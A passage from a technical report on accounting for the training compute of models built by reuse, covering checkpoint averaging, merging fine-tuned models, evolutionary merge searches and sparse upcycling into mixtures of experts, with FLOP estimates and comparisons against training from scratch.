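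ByteDance Seed tested this on dense models with 411 million to 70 billion parameters and on mixture-of-experts models with up to 20 billion active and 200 billion total parameters. Averaging checkpoints from the phase with a constant learning rate raised the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 31.1 to 36.6 for a model with 1.3 billion active parameters, and from 54.3 to 61.6 for one with 10 billion. To compare averaging with decay, the team split the smaller model's run at 1.4 trillion tokens and trained each branch for 250 billion more, one at a constant learning rate and the other with a decaying one. Averaged checkpoints from the constant branch were clearly better than the decayed model early on and about equal to it later.

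In this experiment averaging could replace decay, but it didn't shorten the final run, since both branches used the same number of tokens. Averaging saves compute by making trial runs unnecessary. A decay branch of 250 billion tokens takes about 2.0 × 10²¹ FLOP for this model, or 18% of the compute used up to the split. Tian and colleagues at Ant Group provide a better basis for estimating the saving over a whole run. They ran trial decays of 100 billion tokens each at five points in a run of about 10 trillion tokens, and averages of four earlier checkpoints closely tracked the results. The five trials used 500 billion tokens in total, so a developer who would otherwise have run them all saves about 5% of the main run's compute.

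Their final comparison slightly favours averaging. Starting from a mixture of experts trained on 10.2 trillion tokens, they trained two branches on 400 billion tokens of higher-quality text. The averaged model scored 63.95 across their benchmarks and the decayed model scored 62.67. However, these scores come from the best checkpoint in each branch, chosen using the same benchmarks, and the averaged model was slightly worse at predicting text (a loss of 0.697 against 0.675). Combining averaging and decay brought no further gain, which suggests that they have the same effect. Uniform averaging has since become a common baseline, and *Extra-Merge* (2026) uses it as the standard one for merging during pretraining.

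ByteDance Seed also used averaging to rescue a failed run. The team deliberately trained a small model with too high a learning rate until its loss rose sharply and did not recover. They then resumed from the average of three checkpoints saved before the failure, and training proceeded normally. This can save much more compute than skipping trial decays, but only when a run would otherwise have to start over from the beginning.

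The cumulative compute in this case is that of the run up to the last checkpoint, because that run includes the training of all the earlier checkpoints. For ByteDance Seed's 1.3-billion model at the end of the constant-rate branch, it is about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

### Merging fine-tuned versions of one base

When the parents are separate fine-tuned versions of one base, a merge can beat its best parent, but usually only slightly. The greedy soup of CLIP models gained 0.65 points over its best parent. With a much larger image model, Wortsman and colleagues got 90.94%, compared with 90.78% for the best parent. All the parents in these soups had learned the same task.

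Public fine-tuned models are a harder test, because their makers had different aims. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) took four language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, collected 12 public fine-tuned versions of each, and merged random selections of 2 to 12. On the average of 16 benchmarks, only task arithmetic reliably beat both the base and every parent, generally by less than 1%. TIES scored close to the base, as did two of the newer methods they tried. The TIES result is partly due to its settings, because they kept only the largest 10% of each task vector and then multiplied the merged changes by 0.1, which leaves the weights very near the base. Even so, the study is good evidence that merging whatever is available online adds little general ability.

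Much larger gains in the literature often come from comparing the merge with a parent that was weak on the test. ByteDance Seed cites a merge of WizardLM, a general assistant, with WizardMath that raised WizardLM's score on school mathematics problems from 2.2 to 66.3. A gain that large shows that the merged model inherited WizardMath's skill, but not whether it surpassed WizardMath.

Yadav and colleagues provided early evidence on scale by merging two to eight specialists built from Google's PaLM-2, at sizes from 1 to 64 billion parameters. They divided each merged model's score on the specialists' tasks by the specialists' own scores. For 8-billion-parameter models fine-tuned directly from the pretrained base, this ratio fell from 0.66 with two specialists to 0.39 with eight. With an instruction-tuned base, it fell only from 0.91 to 0.86. Merging generally lowered scores less for larger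 models, and at 64 billion parameters the choice of merging method made little difference.

Wang, Gu and colleagues later fitted a formula to 10,866 merges of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The expected prediction loss of a merge of k specialists, each with N parameters, is

L = L∞(N) + A(N) / (k + b),

where L∞ is a floor that falls as models get larger and b is a small constant. The second term has the same origin as the 1/k in the bowl calculation, since averaging cancels out the differences between the parents. Six of the nine specialists were enough for about 90% of the improvement. Benchmark scores levelled off even sooner, at about three parents in tests on two Llama models.

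The paper concludes that larger models are easier to merge, but its numbers support this only in a limited sense. Going from one specialist to nine cut the loss from about 0.82 to 0.74 at 0.5 billion parameters and from 0.49 to 0.43 at 32 billion. Adding specialists therefore reduced the loss by a similar amount at both sizes, and the larger models did better mainly because their loss floor was lower. The starting point is a specialist picked at random, often one trained on a different subject from the test, so the formula doesn't imply that a nine-way merge beats the mathematics specialist at mathematics.

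This helps explain an apparent conflict with other results. Touayouch, Fosse and colleagues (2025), in *DivMerge*, state that interference worsens as the number of tasks increases, and Yadav and colleagues saw specialists' skills fade as they merged more of them. Adding parents can lower the average loss over many subjects while the merge falls further behind each specialist in that specialist's subject. Merges can also fail abruptly. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) models the disturbance to the base as proportional to the merge coefficient (λ in task arithmetic) and to the square root of the interference between the parents. It notes that developers usually learn whether a merge is destructive only by building and testing it. A survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), reports that merges keep their parents' abilities most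 consistently when the models are similar in scale and the tasks are related.

### Merging compared with joint training

A developer who has all the specialists' data could instead fine-tune one model on everything at once. Small models do clearly better this way. *Altair-Nidhogg* reports that the best merge made without tuning on the test items kept 64% of the specialists' gains, compared with 120% for joint training. Joint training can exceed 100% because the joint model sees every specialist's data. In *Multi-task Code LLMs* (2026), a jointly trained model with 1.5 billion parameters performed 1.3% worse than its specialists on average, while the merges performed 7 to 28% worse. For the larger models in that paper, merging worked better than joint training.

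*When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two specialists trained by reinforcement learning, two merges of them, and a model trained jointly on the same tasks, and found no significant difference at 8 billion parameters. But the test had only 168 tasks, so it could miss a gap of several points, and the merges scored below the other models on a finer measure that gives partial credit. The two specialists had also practised easier and harder versions of the same kind of task, so this was a mild test of merging.

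The case for merging is strongest on tasks that none of the parents trained on. Yadav and colleagues found that, on such tasks, merges of more than six large, instruction-tuned specialists beat a model trained jointly on all the specialists' tasks. On the parents' own tasks, the evidence suggests that joint training does as well or better, though the gap probably shrinks as models grow.

Joint training, which fine-tunes one model on all the data, takes as much compute under 6ND as fine-tuning several specialist models of the same size on one part each. Wang, Gu and colleagues report that merging approaches joint training for a negligible number of GPU-hours, but they can't be counting the training of the specialists. Merging saves compute if the specialists already exist, but a developer who trains them in order to merge them saves almost nothing.

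### Merging specialists that took costly training

Some developers train specialists in order to merge them, mostly for organisational reasons. Cohere's *Command A* (2025) describes a model with 111 billion parameters built this way. Cohere first trained the pretrained model to follow general instructions. Separate teams then trained six specialists from this checkpoint, for code, safety, mathematics, multilingual use, long documents, and answering questions from retrieved sources. Cohere merged the six, trained six new specialists from the result by reinforcement learning and related methods, merged those, and finished with a further round of training it calls polishing. Each team could choose its own data and training method, and the company could rebalance the final model's skills without retraining it.

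Cohere merged its specialists by plain weighted averaging and chose the weighting by manual search. SLERP and task vectors gave no significant improvement. Compatibility between specialists mattered more than the quality of each one. Small differences in formatting could make one specialist damage another's skills in the merge, so the teams added some data from other fields to each specialist's training. On most reasoning benchmarks, the merged model scored within a few percentage points of the reasoning specialists. This is consistent with research on smaller models, where a merge of specialists is a good generalist but slightly worse than each parent in that parent's field.

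In this case the parents' separate training can be a large part of the total. Command A's ancestry includes one pretraining run, the instruction training and twelve specialist runs. If each specialist run took 1% of the pretraining compute, the twelve would add 12%. At 10% each, they would more than double the total. A plain sum of the parents' compute would count the pretraining 36 times, once for each path through the two merges. Only the polishing counts as Command A's own compute, since everything before the second merge is inherited.

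### The three cases in FLOP

We can compare the cases using one 7-billion-parameter model whose pretraining used 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. The merge could combine ten checkpoints of that run, eight versions each fine-tuned with 1% of the pretraining compute, or six specialists each trained with 10% of it.

Own and cumulative compute follow directly, but scratch-equivalent compute has to be estimated. Averaged checkpoints perform about as well as a decayed run of the same length, so the estimate is that run's compute. For the other two cases, joint training gives an upper limit. Joint training means pretraining a base and then training it on all the parents' data, which takes as much compute as the merge's whole ancestry. If the resulting model is at least as good as the merge, the merge's scratch-equivalent compute can't be more than its cumulative compute. This limit may fail on unfamiliar tasks,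 where some merges beat joint training. Scratch-equivalent compute should also be at least the pretraining compute, if the merge is at least as good as the base and the pretraining was efficient.

| Merge | Own compute | Cumulative compute | Scratch-equivalent compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten checkpoints of one run | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 8.4 × 10²² | about 8.4 × 10²² |
| Eight fine-tuned versions, 1% each | 1.2 × 10¹¹ | 9.1 × 10²² | 8.4 to 9.1 × 10²² |
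| Six specialists, 10% each | 8 × 10¹⁰ | 1.3 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²² to 1.3 × 10²³ |

The range is widest for the compute-intensive specialists, because it depends on how much of their skill the merged model retains. Each of these specialists has a cumulative total of 9.2 × 10²² FLOP, below the European Union's 10²³ threshold, while the merged model's cumulative total is above it.

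## Does the search for a good merge count as training?

The own-compute figures for merges cover a single round of arithmetic, done once the developer knows how much weight to give each parent. Cohere's researchers found their weighting by hand. An algorithm can instead search for the weighting by building and testing many candidate merges, using the scores to decide which to try next. This search can take tens of millions of times as much compute as the final merge. But it calculates no gradients, so it is unclear whether it counts as training.

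### How evolutionary merging works

The best-known method comes from the Tokyo company Sakana AI. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024) describes one search over mixing weights and another over the order of layers. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the preprint in January 2025.

In the first search, each candidate is a merge made with DARE and TIES. Every parent gets two numbers, its weight in the merge and the share of its task vector that the merge keeps, so a recipe for three parents is a list of six numbers. An optimiser called CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) looks for good lists in a loop:

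1. Draw a small population of lists at random from a bell-shaped distribution. For six numbers, the default population is nine.
2. Build the merged model for each list and let it answer a set of problems. The share it gets right is its fitness.
3. Move the centre of the distribution towards the lists with the highest fitness, and widen it in the directions that led to better scores.
4. Return to step 1.

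Akiba and colleagues stopped after 1,000 candidates and kept the one with the highest fitness.

The second search keeps every layer's weights fixed and changes the path that tokens take through the layers. The group put the 64 layers of two 32-layer models in sequence, joined three copies of this sequence, and gave each of the 192 positions a switch that includes or skips that layer, which allows 2¹⁹² paths. A layer can receive input from a layer it never followed in training, so CMA-ES also tunes a table of scaling factors for these transitions. Setting all the factors to 1 in a finished model lowered its performance by more than 20%. The search ran for 100 generations of 128 candidates.

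### The Japanese experiments

The main experiment combined three descendants of Mistral-7B: the Japanese model Shisa Gamma and the English mathematics models WizardMath and Abel. The fitness score came from 1,069 school mathematics problems that the group translated into Japanese. An answer counted only if the final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese. The final test used 250 other problems, and a separate suite of nine tasks measured general ability in Japanese.

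| Model | Japanese mathematics | General Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma (parent) | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| WizardMath (parent) | 18.4 | 60.1 |
| Abel (parent) | 30.0 | 56.5 |
| DARE-TIES merge without a search | 35.2 | 66.3 |
| Best parent after fine-tuning on the 1,069 problems | 43.2 | 55.9 |
| Search over mixing weights | 52.0 | 70.5 |
| Search over layer order | 36.4 | 53.2 |
| Both searches | 55.2 | 66.2 |

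Searching over mixing weights raised the score by about 17 points compared with merging the same parents at standard settings. The weights it found add up to nearly 2, so the best merge amplified the parents' changes instead of averaging them. The two results that involve layer order may be slightly too high, because the group tried every pairing and order of models and reported the best.

The parents scored low partly because of the language requirement. WizardMath solves 83.2% of such problems in English, so the search mostly made an existing skill usable in Japanese.

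The vision-language experiment used the same settings to merge Shisa Gamma with the language part of LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, a model that answers questions about images. On 500 questions in Japanese, the merge scored 19.7 and LLaVA scored 14.3 on a measure of word overlap with the reference answers. On 50 harder questions about Japanese scenes, the merge scored 51.2 and LLaVA scored 41.1. A TIES merge without a search scored 16.0 on the first set and 46.5 on the second, so the search accounts for only part of the gain.

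### What a search costs

Scoring a candidate takes only forward passes, at 2N FLOP per token. If a search tries k candidates and each one processes t tokens of questions and answers, then

search compute ≈ k × t × 2N.

Building the candidates adds almost nothing to this.

*MERGE³* estimates that scoring the 1,000 candidates in Sakana's first search took about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The formula gives the same total if each problem took about 270 tokens, which is plausible for a short question and a worked answer. The search took about 1/21,000 of the compute used to pretrain Llama-2-7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOP), a model of about the same size as the candidates. One parent, Shisa Gamma, builds on a model that was further trained on 100 billion tokens of Japanese, which took about 4.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about a thousand times as much as the search.

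The layer search tried more candidates (12,800) on fewer problems (200 each). At 270 tokens per problem and 10 billion parameters, the size of the resulting model, the search took roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

These numbers are large compared with ordinary fine-tuning, though. Akiba and colleagues fine-tuned the parents for three passes over the same 1,069 problems, which takes about 3.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per run if the texts are equally long. The search over mixing weights therefore used about a hundred times as much compute as the fine-tuning run it beat, so the comparison is fair in terms of data but not compute.

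Chip time is a misleading measure of the compute these searches use. *MERGE³* estimates that evaluating the 1,000 candidates would take 62 days on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. This implies the card would run at under 1% of its peak speed, partly because generating answers one token at a time leaves most of the chip idle. Estimating FLOP from those 62 days at the 30 to 50% of peak typical of training would overstate the search's compute about a hundredfold.

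Some searches need less compute. *MERGE³* proposes a method that tests 175 candidates on 20 to 100 problems each and estimates their scores on the rest statistically. It needs about 7.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, but the resulting models solved 34 to 42% of the Japanese problems, against 49% for Sakana's model. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* reports that Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of the scores so far to pick the next candidate, also needs far fewer evaluations.

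### A classifier evolved from random weights

In all these cases the parents had already learned the skills that the search combined. Sakana's follow-up, *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025), used untrained parents. It started from random weights and evolved a network with 19,210 weights to recognise handwritten digits, without using gradients.

The M2N2 method keeps an archive of 20 models. At each step it picks two, cuts both lists of weights at the same random point, and merges them in one proportion before the cut and the reverse proportion after it. In the experiment that starts from random weights, it also adds random noise, which supplies values that neither parent had. The new model enters the archive if it outperforms the worst one there. Two other rules keep the archive varied. The first, competition, splits a fixed reward for each training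 example among the models that get it right, so a model gains more by solving examples that others miss. The second, attraction, favors pairing the first parent with a model that does well where that parent does badly.

M2N2 ended with clearly higher accuracy than the other merging methods and about the same accuracy as CMA-ES applied directly to all 19,210 weights. Ten runs took about an hour on ordinary processors, compared with 15 hours for CMA-ES. The task is very easy by current standards, but the accounting is unusually clear because the classifier inherited no compute and never had a gradient step. Everything it can do came from scoring candidates and keeping the better ones, so its training compute is practically zero if scoring doesn't count.

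The group also merged two descendants of Llama-2-7B: WizardMath and AgentEvol, which was trained to act in simulated environments such as an online shop. After 1,000 evaluations, M2N2's merge scored 40.2 on mathematics, about half of WizardMath's 74.2, and 86.8 on web shopping, close to AgentEvol's 88.9. WizardMath had scored 0 on web shopping, and AgentEvol 6.3 on mathematics. The search took about a day on four H100 chips. At full speed, the chips could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP in that time, or 0.4% of Llama-2-7B's pretraining compute, but the search probably used far less.

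### Should the search count?

Developers normally leave evaluation out of training compute because testing a finished model doesn't change its weights. This applies to Sakana's final test on 250 problems. But the scores on the million or so answers that candidates wrote during the search determined the six numbers in the recipe, which in turn determined all 7 billion weights. The discarded candidates are also part of the search because CMA-ES uses the ranking of the whole population to generate the next population.

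*EvoGM* (2026) shows how much the search can matter. It compares a learned search method with CMA-ES on a merge of 20 image classifiers, using the same parents and the same number of iterations. Average accuracy was nearly equal, at 63.6% for the learned method and 62.7% for CMA-ES. But the learned method's model scored 81% on satellite photographs and 46% on house numbers, while the CMA-ES model scored 48% and 90%. The parents' training compute was identical, so the difference in skills comes entirely from the search.

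Methods that everyone calls training also work by scoring candidates. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned all the weights of language models with billions of parameters without a backward pass, and report better results than standard reinforcement learning. At each step, the method adds random noise εᵢ to the weights θ, scores each of n noisy copies, and updates the weights. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) gives the update as

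θ_new = θ + α × (Z₁ε₁ + Z₂ε₂ + … + Zₙεₙ) / n,

where Zᵢ is a copy's score relative to the others and α is the step size. Each copy contributes in proportion to its score, and the ones that scored below average push the weights the other way.

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, simplify this further. Their method, RandOpt, makes thousands of noisy copies of a pretrained model at once, keeps the best 50, and lets them vote on each answer. They call the guessing and scoring phase training, and they match its FLOP to that of the gradient-based methods they compare it with. RandOpt mostly equals or beats those methods on models with up to 8 billion parameters, though the vote gives it an advantage over methods that answer only once. Some of the gain is superficial, since on one set of school mathematics problems 19.0 points came from fixing the format of answers and 12.3 from solving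 more problems. *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026) points out that RandOpt and evolution strategies take the same samples and differ only in how they use the scores. Evolution strategies use them to average the noise, while RandOpt uses them to choose which copies to keep. It would be odd to count the scoring as training compute for only one of the two methods.

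The best argument against counting the search is that choosing mixing weights resembles tuning a learning rate, which developers treat as research and not as part of the final run. *Model Merging* (2026), a doctoral thesis, supports the comparison by proving that after one epoch of full-batch gradient descent, a parent's task vector is exactly the negative gradient times the learning rate. Adding such vectors is therefore the same as taking one gradient step on all the tasks together, and the mixing weights only set how far to move in the directions found by the parents' training. For longer training, the equivalence is approximate.

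This argument points to a real inconsistency. The losing runs in a learning-rate sweep also help to choose the final weights, but cumulative compute leaves them out because the model doesn't descend from them. However, a tuned training run still has a large compute figure without its sweep, while a merge without its search has almost none. The argument also depends on the search having only a few numbers to set, so it doesn't apply to the digit classifier or to evolution strategies, which change every weight.

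A second objection is that a FLOP of search may indicate little about capability. Six numbers can't store new facts, so a longer search soon stops helping, and the scaling laws that justify using compute as a warning sign come from gradient training. RandOpt also levels off as the number of guesses grows, and it achieves almost nothing on a model without pretraining. These limits justify reporting search compute separately, but not leaving it out. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) extends gradient-free methods to pretraining and finds that they need large populations there. A rule that excluded scoring would assign no training compute to a model pretrained this way.

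On balance, evaluations should count as own compute if the developer used their scores to select or change the weights, regardless of what the test was called. This includes evaluations of discarded candidates. The rule would also cover choosing a run's best checkpoint by its validation score, but that usually adds negligible compute.

Counting Sakana's first search raises the merged model's own compute from roughly 5 × 10¹⁰ to 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a factor of about 80 million. Cumulative compute hardly changes, since the search would add only 0.005% even to Llama-2-7B's total.

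### When the search uses the final test

If a developer computes fitness on the same benchmark later used to evaluate the model, the search takes the same amount of compute, but the final score is a less reliable measure of the model's ability. Suppose 1,000 candidates each have a true accuracy of 50%, and the developer tests each on 250 problems. Their scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. If the scores were independent, the best would be about 60%, and the developer would report a ten-point gain that doesn't exist. In practice the inflation is smaller, because merges of the same parents tend to get the same problems right.

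Akiba and colleagues avoided this by keeping their 250 test problems out of the search. Their data came from the GSM8K benchmark, and the mathematics parent models had already trained on its training problems, so the team used problems from its test set for the search. GSM8K is therefore no longer a clean test of the merged model.

A recent case is harder to judge. In *Darwin Family*, Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026) merged two 27-billion-parameter models in about five hours on one H100. The merged model scored 86.9% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, while its parents scored 85.5% and 86.2%. It beat the better parent by one or two questions. The researchers chose the final model by its performance on reasoning benchmarks, and if GPQA Diamond was among them, selection alone could explain a lead of that size.

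An inflated score also raises the estimate of scratch-equivalent compute, and therefore the reuse credit, because an analyst who takes the score at face value will choose a comparison model that is stronger than the child.

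## What does turning a dense model into a mixture of experts save?

Merging keeps a model the same size and usually adds almost no training, whereas sparse upcycling makes the model several times larger, and developers normally follow it with a training run of hundreds of billions of tokens or more. Several groups have trained the same mixture of experts from random weights to see how much training the dense parent saves. In most of their experiments, the upcycled model's advantage shrank as training went on, and in some it disappeared.

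### From one feed-forward block to many experts

Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Upcycling*, introduced the method on Google's T5 language models and on Vision Transformers, which classify images. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the layers to convert. They usually converted half of them.
2. In each chosen layer, replace the feed-forward block with several experts (usually 32), each an exact copy of that block.
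3. Copy all the other weights unchanged, including the attention layers and the remaining feed-forward blocks.
4. Add a router with random weights to each converted layer.
5. Continue training with the parent's settings, picking up its learning-rate schedule where it stopped.

Copying a dense model's weights into experts takes practically no compute. Copying turned the smallest T5 model, with 248 million parameters, into a mixture of experts with 2 billion. Each token goes through about two experts per converted layer, so compute per token rises much less than the parameter count.

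The new model can start out computing exactly what its parent did. A converted layer's output is a weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs,

y = w₁E₁(x) + w₂E₂(x).

If the experts are identical and the router's weights add up to 1, then y = E(x), whichever experts the router picks. But Komatsuzaki and colleagues saw an initial drop in quality. Their router left some tokens without any expert, and its weights didn't add up to 1 unless rescaled. Rescaling helped the image models but slightly hurt the language models, so they used it only for the image models.

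Newer mixtures of experts often use many small experts, so a whole feed-forward block doesn't fit into one of them. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes a solution in Nvidia's training software. In its example, the developer cuts a block into two halves and copies each half, which gives four half-size experts. The developer also duplicates the router's starting weights, so that the router always picks one copy of each half. Together, the two chosen experts reproduce the dense model's output with about the same compute per token.

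### Why identical experts have to diverge

Right after the copying, the extra parameters are useless because eight copies of a block hold no more information than one. The model gains from its larger size only if the experts become different from one another.

The experts diverge slowly at first. When they are identical and the router's weights add up to 1, changing those weights doesn't change the output, so the prediction error gives the router no gradient. The experts do get gradients, but each expert's gradient is the one the original block would have received for the same token, multiplied by the router's weight. Two experts that always received the same tokens with the same weights would stay identical, so they diverge only because the random router sends them different tokens.

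*Drop-Upcycling* (Nakamura, Akiba and colleagues, 2025) makes the experts differ more at the start by randomizing part of each copy. A feed-forward block expands each token's list of numbers into a longer list of hidden units and then compresses it. The method picks a random half of the hidden units in each expert and replaces all the weights into and out of them with random numbers that have the same mean and spread as the old ones. The half is chosen separately for each expert, so when a token goes through two experts, about a quarter of the hidden units still have their original weights in both.

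They compared this with other starting points for a mixture of eight experts built from a dense model with 1.5 billion parameters, and trained each version on 500 billion tokens. The scores are averages over 12 Japanese and English tests.

| Starting point | Average score |
|---|---|
| Dense parent | 32.5 |
| Random weights throughout | 34.5 |
| Exact copies | 37.4 |
| Copies with random experts | 38.9 |
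| Copies with added noise | 39.1 |
| Copies with half of each expert redrawn | 40.3 |

The model in the fourth row keeps the parent's attention layers and embeddings but none of its feed-forward weights, and in a run of this length it still does better than exact copying. On shorter runs, exact copying can do better. Komatsuzaki and colleagues found that random experts took a long time to catch up with copied ones, and Nakamura and colleagues found that redrawing 10 or 25% of the hidden units looked promising early on but later fell behind redrawing 50%.

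Adding noise helped here, but Komatsuzaki and colleagues found that small amounts had almost no effect and large amounts did harm. *SPRI* (2026) warns that unstructured changes can damage what the parent model learned, especially if the developer can't do a long training run afterwards to repair the damage.

### What Komatsuzaki's comparisons measured

In the most quoted result from *Sparse Upcycling*, a dense image model needed another 58% of its original training time to gain one percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet with ten labelled examples per class. The upcycled version needed only 13%. Upcycled language models also beat the dense models they were made from by 1.5 to 2 points on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, after 46 to 55% extra training.

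These comparisons help someone who already has a dense model decide how to improve it. They don't measure reuse credit, because both options start from the parent's weights and the gain comes from changing the architecture. Measuring how much compute reusing the weights saved requires comparing the upcycled model with the same mixture of experts trained from scratch.

Komatsuzaki and colleagues also ran that comparison and reported that the language model trained from scratch needed about 120% of the dense parent's compute to catch up. Later papers interpret this figure in a way the original data don't support. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a parent trained on 2 trillion tokens. In its example, a from-scratch model catches up at 2.4 trillion tokens, when the upcycled one has trained on only 0.4 trillion, so upcycling saves up to 2 trillion. *Scaling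 Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Liew, Kato and Takase, 2025) repeats the example.

In the original chart, however, the horizontal axis shows extra training time for both models, as a share of the time spent on the dense parent. Neither curve includes the parent's own training. The curves meet at about 120%, where both models perform equally well after the same amount of new training, about 1.2 times the parent's compute, so upcycling has saved nothing at that point.

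The paper's detailed results rule out the other reading, under which an upcycled model with 20% extra compute would match a from-scratch model with 120%. The from-scratch model predicted 70.12% of held-out tokens correctly after only 89%, while the upcycled model predicted 69.78% correctly after 60% extra.

The mistaken reading also implies an implausibly large saving. Training the mixture of experts takes more compute per token than training its dense parent, 1.75 times as much in a common design with eight experts. Skipping 2 trillion tokens of the mixture's training would therefore save 1.75 times as much compute as the parent took to train.

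### How the credit falls

On a chart like Komatsuzaki's, the reuse credit is the horizontal distance from the upcycled model's curve to the from-scratch curve at the same performance, so it is zero where the curves cross and negative after that.

The table shows compute as a share of the parent model's and gives rough estimates of the credit, interpolated linearly between the published results for the smallest language model.

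| Own compute | Upcycled accuracy | From-scratch accuracy | Reuse credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69.78 | 69.52 | about 13% |
| 89% | 70.22 | 70.12 | about 7% |
| about 120% | equal | equal | 0 |

These are small differences between single runs, so the middle figure especially could be off by several points. But an extra FLOP clearly improves the upcycled model less than it improves an equally good model trained from scratch, whose experts could develop separately from the start.

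The credit can be large much earlier in training. In the image experiments, a small upcycled model scored 38.73 on the pretraining task after extra training equal to 19% of the parent's compute, while a model trained from scratch needed 73% to score 38.77. The credit was therefore about 54% of the parent's compute, and upcycling cut the new training needed by nearly three quarters.

Even at the moment of copying, the credit is usually smaller than the parent's compute, because it equals the compute that a mixture of experts would need to match the dense parent from scratch, and mixtures of experts learn more per FLOP. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a dense model and a mixture of experts with the same number of active parameters, and the mixture reached the dense model's final performance with about a third of the compute. If that ratio held for an upcycled model, its credit would start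 at about a third of the parent's compute. The ratio comes from runs of only 130 billion tokens and a design with 64 small experts.

Part of the parent's compute is therefore wasted if the developer wanted a mixture of experts all along. Komatsuzaki and colleagues ran a fairly clean test of this on a larger image model. They trained a dense parent for seven passes over the data, upcycled it, and trained the result for seven more, with a setting that keeps compute per image close to the dense model's. The upcycled model scored 51.91, beating the 50.42 of a mixture of experts trained from scratch for seven passes, a comparison that leaves out the parent's training. When the parent's training is counted, the fair comparison is a mixture trained from scratch for fourteen passes, which uses about the same total compute and scored clearly higher, at 54.84.

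The credit also depends on the test, as it did for InstructGPT. After fine-tuning on SuperGLUE, the upcycled language model scored 79.23 at 60% extra compute, while the from-scratch model scored 76.82 at 89%. By that measure, the credit at 60% was more than twice the 13% in the table.

### Later experiments with language models

Muennighoff and colleagues found a much earlier crossover. They turned OLMo-1B, a dense model trained on 2 trillion tokens, into a mixture of eight experts with two active per token, and trained it on another 610 billion tokens. An otherwise identical model trained from scratch caught up at about 500 billion tokens and was ahead at 600 billion.

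OLMoE gives the crossover as 25% of the dense model's compute, against Komatsuzaki's 120%, but the 25% is a ratio of tokens. If the experts were full copies of OLMo's feed-forward blocks, each token took about 1.7 times as much compute as in the dense model, and the crossover was at a little over 40%, still far below 120%.

The paper offers some plausible reasons for the difference. Komatsuzaki's T5 models have an encoder and a decoder, while OLMo only has a decoder. In the encoder, Komatsuzaki's router picks the best tokens for each expert, while Muennighoff's router picks the best experts for each token. OLMo-1B had also trained on far more text than is usual for its size, so its weights may have settled where the copied experts couldn't easily become different from each other, and adding noise didn't fix this. Liew and colleagues' scaling law is consistent with this explanation, since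 it predicts slower progress after upcycling the longer the parent trained.

The crossover, as a percentage of the parent's compute, also falls simply because the parent was trained on more tokens. If the parent's tokens double and the crossover stays at the same number of new tokens, the percentage halves. A percentage measured on one model is therefore a poor guide to another.

Muennighoff and colleagues trained OLMoE-1B-7B from scratch because they planned a run of 5 trillion tokens and wanted to change settings that an upcycled model would have inherited, such as how the dense model's weights were initialized. The Allen Institute for AI still trains its mixture-of-experts models from scratch. In *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) explain that they don't upcycle because the head start in the OLMoE experiment didn't last.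 Their decision relies on the earlier experiment, so it isn't further evidence that the head start fades.

Other developers have been more positive. In Nvidia's *Upcycling Large Language Models into Mixture of Experts* (2024), He, Khattar and colleagues upcycled Nemotron-4 15B and trained it on 1 trillion tokens. The resulting mixture scored 67.6% on MMLU, compared with 65.3% for the dense model after another trillion tokens of the same text. Like Komatsuzaki's 13% and 58%, this is an advantage over continuing to train a dense model, not a reuse credit. The comparison also matches tokens rather than compute, which favours the mixture if it had more active parameters.

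The developers of Skywork-MoE, a Chinese model from 2024, proposed upcycling if the budget for the new run is less than twice what the dense model took. Liew and colleagues, who summarise this rule of thumb, call it rough. It would have been badly wrong for OLMo-1B, because it recommends upcycling even for runs more than four times as long as the one at which the from-scratch model caught up.

Drop-Upcycling may postpone the crossover or remove it. Nakamura and colleagues report that their models improved about as fast as models trained from scratch and stayed ahead throughout. If the gap in loss stayed constant, the credit in FLOP would grow, because each further improvement takes more compute than the last. But the runs ended at 57 to 77% of the parent's compute, when even exact copying was still ahead of training from scratch, so they were too short to show that the advantage is permanent.

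The paper reports that the upcycled model in its largest experiment matches a dense model with 13 billion parameters for about a quarter of the training FLOP. That figure excludes the FLOP used to train the parent model, so the reported saving depends heavily on what is counted.

| Model | Own compute (10²² FLOP) | Cumulative compute (10²² FLOP) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 3.7B, 1 trillion tokens (the parent) | 2.70 | 2.70 | 38.7 |
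| Dense 3.7B, 2.1 trillion tokens | 5.58 | 5.58 | 41.1 |
| Mixture of experts from scratch | 1.98 | 1.98 | 40.1 |
| Mixture of experts by Drop-Upcycling | 1.98 | 4.68 | 44.4 |
| Dense 13B | 7.43 | 7.43 | 44.5 |

The upcycled model took 63% of the larger model's compute if the parent's training is included, and 27% if it isn't. Even 63% is a good result, and the upcycled model also beats the 3.7-billion-parameter model that simply trained for longer. But nobody trained the mixture from scratch with 4.68 × 10²² FLOP, which would show whether training the dense model first was worthwhile.

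### An upcycled model from 2026

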